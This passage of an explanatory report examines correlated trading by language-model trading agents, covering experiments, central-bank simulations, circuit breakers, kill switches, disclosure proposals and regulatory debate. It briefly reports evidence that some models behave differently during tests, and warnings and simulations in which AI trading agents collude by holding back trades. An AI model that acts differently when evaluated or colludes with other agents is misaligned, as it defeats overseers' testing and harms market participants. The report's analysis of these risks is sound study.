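| Total | 33 | 87 | 125 | 70 |

When the explanatory text replaced the factual text, the agents went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. Mistral's agents never sold, but most of them did not trade at all with the factual text. More of them bought with the explanatory text, and Mistral's share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, although it supplied a third of the agents in both cases.

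When each family has the same number of agents, a family's share of the orders is its trading rate divided by the sum of all three rates. Mistral's share was 14.0 / (14.0 + 48.0 + 18.0), or 17.5 per cent, with the factual text and 74.7 / (74.7 + 40.0 + 15.3), or 57.4 per cent, with the explanatory one. A text that changed every family's rate by the same proportion would change the number of orders but not the shares.

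A supervisor who counted the models in use would therefore have seen the same three equal suppliers both times. Measuring the concentration of actual orders would not have helped much either. The usual index, the sum of the squared shares, was 0.441 with the factual text and 0.438 with the explanatory text, because one dominant model family had replaced another. The index could not show that the dominant family was selling in the first case and buying in the second.

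Large changes in which models trade need not move the market. Li and Bandyopadhyay compared a factual announcement that a company would issue new shares with a version that added interpretation. With the interpretation, Qwen's share of orders was 48 points higher and Llama's was 61 points lower, but net sales were 29, compared with 26 without it, because the model families' responses offset one another. Mixing models provided some protection against one-sided trading in this experiment. After the interpreted announcement, every order was a purchase in markets where all 15 agents came from Mistral, and every order was a sale in markets with only Qwen. Only four of the 30 mixed markets were entirely one-sided.

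The explanatory texts changed several things at once, including length and what other traders were supposedly doing, so the layoff result does not show which change mattered. In a better-controlled second study, researchers wrote six new events and chose their main test in advance. They added one favourable and one unfavourable judgement to identical facts and ran 1,500 pairs of markets for each event, then repeated everything with different wording. The added judgements shifted an average of 21 per cent of orders from one model family to another in the main experiment and 14 per cent in the repeat. The same families gained and lost under both wordings in only three of the six events, so the results could not be used to predict which model would dominate after a given announcement.

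The judgements reduced net buying in every event. In the main experiment, agents had bought about six more shares per market than they sold, and with the judgements this difference fell to roughly zero. Companies, journalists and data suppliers choose such words, so they may unintentionally influence which firms' models trade.

These experiments used small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond less to wording. The layoff and share-issue markets had standing orders for 300 shares on each side, far more than the agents traded, so the agents' orders could hardly move the price. The assets had no stated fundamental value, so Li and Bandyopadhyay could not tell whether the change in orders made prices more or less accurate.

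Programs running the same model have also traded on both sides of a market with real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers programs that bought and sold cryptocurrency tokens, all running on the same Qwen model. Some bursts of trading looked like herding, but 92.9 per cent of trades fell in five-minute periods when the programs were both buying and selling the same token. Because the model was the same throughout, this mix probably came from the users' settings and written strategies. Programs on the most active setting traded 16.8 per cent of the times they ran, compared with 2.8 per cent on the least active. The orders may still have been unbalanced, because a period with fifty purchases and one sale would count towards the 92.9 per cent.

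## Proposals to detect and limit correlated trading

In the experiments, a language model could follow the crowd, ignore it or not trade at all, depending on what its prompt contained, so regulators can tell little about how firms will trade from a list of the models they use. Regulators and researchers have proposed measures for every stage of correlated trading, from the inputs firms share to forced sales. Most of these are still drafts or open questions, and the American markets regulator has withdrawn its own proposal.

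### Testing AI managers in a simulated market

On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more alike.

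In a speech that month, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, also suggested testing whether programs could include public policy aims among their goals and whether markets need new limits on trading. The Bank already runs exercises in which firms respond to an imagined shock, learn what the others did and respond again. Language models could repeat such an exercise thousands of times with small changes.

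Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the project as still under way in late November, and the partners have announced no results. The results will depend heavily on the simulation's design. Language models ignored the crowd in Hansen and Lee's trading game but often repeated false ratings in Hu and Zhao's test. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently during tests. Comparisons within the simulation, such as one supplier against five, should therefore be more reliable than estimates of how far real prices would fall.

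The simulation's stated focus on portfolio decisions covers the second and third links (similar advice and similar positions). To also test price pressure and forced selling, it would need both prices that respond to orders and managers who can receive margin calls.

### Does a halt calm selling or hasten it?

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which stop all trading once prices have fallen by a set amount. Today trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent.

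Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein explained in 1991 how a trading halt could help. In a crash, buyers do not know what price they will pay by the time their orders reach the market, so they stay away just when sellers need them. During a halt, the exchange can show how many shares are for sale, and buyers can arrive together.

But a halt can also make investors sell sooner. Suppose a fund must sell $100 million of shares by the close and the market is down 6 per cent. Without a circuit breaker, the fund would spread the sale over the afternoon. If a halt at 7 per cent could leave it stuck with the shares, it would sell immediately, which would help cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

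| Episode | First halt | Next threshold | What happened after trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | Dow down 350 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 550 points (7.1%), market closes | Reached it in about 25 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | CSI 300 index down 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, market closes | Reached it in about two minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | S&P 500 down 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Never reached it |

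China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. In the American market in 2020, the second threshold was six points beyond the first, and a working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but prices do seem to have had room to settle. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12 per cent down, one point short of the second halt.

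These cases cannot settle the question, because a market reaches a threshold only on days when many people already want to sell. Prices in 1997 and 2016 might have fallen just as fast without a halt. Still, the pattern suggests that widely spaced thresholds are safer, especially if trading programs can sell ahead of a halt within seconds. If many of those programs ran on the same model, they might all sell ahead of the halt at the same price, though no experiment has tested this.

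### Kill switches

A kill switch turns off a particular trading program, whereas a circuit breaker responds to prices and stops everyone from trading. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Breeden asked, as a question for simulations to explore, whether the market as a whole needs something similar to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, makes the idea sound further advanced than that. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September, though he may have meant AI systems in general.

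Switching off the programs would help only if they were selling more than they were buying. Suppose that in one minute investors want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 80,000. If programs account for 60,000 of the sales and 20,000 of the purchases, switching them off leaves 40,000 sales and 60,000 purchases, and the price should recover. If they account for 40,000 of the sales and 50,000 of the purchases, switching them off leaves 60,000 sales and 30,000 purchases, and the price should fall further. In August 2007, hedge funds that had been acting as market makers seem to have withdrawn, and prices then fell faster.

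Somebody would also have to decide within minutes that AI was the cause, but months after the July 2026 sell-off, nobody has established whether AI tools played any part in it.

Volatility fell during ChatGPT outages in both main studies. The outages resembled kill switches, but they removed a source of advice, mostly on ordinary days, whereas a kill switch would cancel orders during a crash.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that trading programs could make markets brittle and highly correlated. In a speech on 11 November 2026, he said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Neither kind of halt is much use against collusion, because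 programs that learn to hold back their trades, as in Dou and colleagues' simulations, leave prices inaccurate without causing the sudden fall that would prompt a halt.

### Labels and records

In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, named correlated markets as one of the main risks from AI and urged authorities to close gaps in their data. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter counts 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management.

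These practices would make each firm more careful with its own models, but many careful firms could still sell the same share at the same time. The Bank of England warned in its November assessment that AI agents could strain markets even when each worked as intended.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose labelling financial products that use AI, giving supervisors more staff and computing power, and making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. With a standard label, Meng and Chen would not have needed their unreliable classifier, but the label would still not show which model each firm used.

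A more useful record would show which model and version a firm used, who supplied it, what data it read, what it recommended, what the person in charge did with the advice and what order followed. Supervisors could then check each step separately. Suppose the order imbalance in a share among firms using one model rises from 0.02 to 0.12 in the week after the supplier updates the model, while the imbalance among other firms rises from 0.02 to 0.05. News probably explains 0.03 of the first group's increase and the update the other 0.07. Supervisors could study every update this way, much as researchers studied Morningstar's rule change.

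Records of human overrides would show how much of the shared advice firms act on. If two firms decide independently and each follows the same engine 90 per cent of the time, both act on the same recommendation 81 per cent of the time. If each follows it half the time, the figure is 25 per cent. A low override rate would not show whether managers had checked the advice and agreed with it or had approved it without checking.

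Kohli's simulation of automated wealth advice suggests that knowing which models are in use would not be enough to predict market-wide selling. He ran 240 simulated markets with different settings and calculated a fragility index for the first half of each, using the AI accounts' combined orders, public prices and an estimate of price impact. In the markets he held out for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in the severity of selling in the second half, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The index had an advantage because it assumes the same relationship between orders and prices as the simulation does, but the comparison is a reason to collect data on orders as well as on models.

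Firms will resist handing over such records, because a leak could be expensive. Rivals who worked out what Situational Awareness owned sold those shares short. Kohli suggests that each platform report only a total, with a little random noise added to protect individual clients. He estimates that with 100,000 clients, the noise would typically distort the measure of how alike the clients are by 0.2 per cent. Such a total would reveal one-sided selling but not whether a shared model caused it.

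### The SEC's withdrawn rule

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a conduct rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology with their clients. Each firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the client's and, if so, remove that effect. For example, a broker could not have used an app that steered people towards options because options earned the broker higher fees.

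In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned that if firms adopted uniform models, their predictions could become highly correlated and increase herding. Gensler often raised this concern as chair of the SEC, and in October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that a financial crisis caused by AI was nearly unavoidable without regulation. He also explained that his agency would find it hard to act because its rules apply to individual institutions, whereas the danger comes from many institutions relying on the same model or data supplier.

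The proposed rule could have reduced correlated trading only where a conflict of interest caused the similar recommendations, as when a supplier steers all its clients into its own funds. An engine that recommended Nvidia to ten million clients without a conflict of interest would have complied.

Opponents mainly criticized the proposal's breadth. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against it, objected that its definition of the technology could cover spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, under a new chairman, along with 13 other proposals. The withdrawal provides little evidence about whether regulators should act on herding, since the proposal barely addressed it.

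### Why different selling rules helped and different models did not

Kohli also used his simulation to compare ways of preventing AI-managed accounts from selling at the same time. In the main version, the accounts held 5 per cent of a market made up of 20 large American companies. Half of the accounts cut their holdings when volatility rose, and 30 per cent sold half of theirs after losing 15 per cent. He measured harm by the size of the five-day fall caused by the accounts, using the level exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. Without any remedy, this ranged from 1.4 to 2 per cent across runs.

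| Change to the accounts | Change in the severity of the worst falls (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten model providers | 0% (±5) |
| Make most of the advice specific to each client | +6% (±3) |
| Add a large random element to each client's advice | +12% (±4) |
| Vary the settings of the automatic selling rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
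| Cap the accounts' trading on days when it is very heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Combine the last three | −63% (±4) |

Using ten providers did not help because the market-wide selling came from the automatic rules, not the models' recommendations. The rules responded to the same prices and volatility measure whichever model a client used.

More varied advice even made the worst falls slightly deeper, because Kohli assumes that price impact grows with the square root of an order's size, so the first units sold move the price most. For example, in a market with two shares, A and B, the selling rules might produce one unit of sales in each. If clients' opinions differ and cancel out, both prices fall by √1, or 1 per cent, and so does the market. If clients agree and move three units from B to A, A has two units of net buying and rises by √2, or 1.4 per cent, while B has four units of net selling and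 falls by √4, or 2 per cent. The average fall is only 0.3 per cent.

Shared opinions therefore partly hid the common selling, but also pushed A and B apart. When price impact is proportional to order size, the average fall is 1 per cent in both cases. The effect also largely disappeared under that assumption in Kohli's simulation.

Varying the rules spreads out the volatility levels that trigger sales. Suppose accounts with $10 billion of shares all sell half of them when yearly volatility reaches 20 per cent. At a price impact of 0.33 per cent per $1 billion, the $5 billion of sales lowers prices by about 1.7 per cent in one day, which raises volatility and may set off other sellers. If the triggers are spread evenly between 15 and 25 per cent, each one-point rise in volatility triggers only $0.5 billion of sales, which lowers prices by about 0.17 per cent. The full $5 billion still reaches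 the market if volatility rises to 25 per cent, but buyers have longer to respond.

The best remedy depended on the type of rule. For accounts that responded to volatility, varying the settings reduced the severity of the worst falls by 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. For accounts that responded to losses, slower trading reduced the severity by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different proportions of shares were already reaching their loss limits at different times.

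Using several providers still helps if one model is wrong, since a false signal at one of ten equal providers did far less damage than the same signal at a dominant one. Kohli also says that diverse models reduce crowding in individual shares, but in his own figures the effect of ten providers is small. They reduced price distortions between shares by 5 per cent (±3) when the accounts traded heavily on the models' opinions. In the main version, the reduction was 1 per cent and could have been due to chance. More personal advice reduced the distortions by 15 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

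Spreading sales over five days could let other traders sell first, as investors did in 1987 when they saw the portfolio insurers' backlog of sales. Kohli acknowledges that his simulated market contains no traders who anticipate what the accounts will do. If such traders knew that a large sale had four more days to run, they could undo much of the benefit. The simulated accounts also follow formulas rather than using language models, with opinions set to be about as correlated as Ross and colleagues found for real models.

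An adviser might also struggle to explain why two clients with the same savings and risk tolerance have different selling rules. In the simulation, the combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients on average, but some would sell before a recovery and others after a further fall. The remedy is one researcher's proposal and is not on Breeden's list of possible safeguards.

### The case against acting

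There is little evidence that shared AI models have harmed a real market. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, the Bank's committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. In its October 2026 survey, 46 per cent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, Business Quarter reports. These figures cover every kind of task. Meng and Chen found no reliable sign that American funds using AI trade more alike.

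Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm. The Bank disagreed, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Cecchetti and colleagues recommend phasing rules in, because early rules can slow useful innovation and late ones may come after control has been lost. Thin evidence is a stronger argument against trading limits than against record-keeping, because better records would improve the evidence.

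Limits on similar trades can also make prices less accurate. If bad news makes shares worth 10 per cent less but automated accounts must take five days to sell, anyone who buys in the first few days may pay too much. Kohli's simulation could not detect this loss of accuracy, because it assumes that the AI accounts' opinions contain no information about what companies are worth. It therefore treats all their trading as a distortion and any reduction in it as an improvement.

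Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has long warned that rules can create the uniformity they are meant to control. With colleagues he showed in 2004 that prices become more volatile when every firm must obey the same kind of risk limit. Suppose a bank's limit allows a loss of more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. The largest holding it permits is

holding = $10 million / (2.33 × daily volatility)

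where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed loss exceeds 1 per cent of the time. At a daily volatility of 1 per cent, the bank can hold about $430 million of shares.

If daily volatility doubles from 1 to 2 per cent for ten days, a bank that measures it over the past 20 days gets 1.58 per cent and has to sell 37 per cent of its shares to stay within its limit. A bank that measures it over 500 days gets 1.03 per cent and has to sell only 3 per cent, or nothing if it was a little below its limit. It may even buy some of what the first bank is selling. If a regulator makes every bank use the 20-day measure because it responds faster to danger, the second bank has to sell as well.

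If every firm had to pass the same test before using an AI model, many might choose the same one, whichever passed most easily. In later work with Andreas Uthemann, Danielsson argues that AI's speed and reliance on shared data will make crises faster and more severe.

Regulators could instead rely on tools that limit forced selling, whatever caused the original trades. Cecchetti and colleagues list leverage limits, margin requirements and rules that slow withdrawals from funds, and they think existing tools, with some refinements, are broadly sufficient. In the earlier margin-call example, with a 25 per cent margin requirement, a 5 per cent fall forced the fund to sell $60 million of shares. If the requirement were always 40 per cent, the same fall would force it to sell only about $19 million.

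The higher margin would also leave the fund with less money to buy shares that others were selling too cheaply. Because the requirement is fixed, a rise in measured volatility would not by itself force sales, unlike in Danielsson's example. But funds that had all borrowed up to the limit would still have to sell when prices fell.
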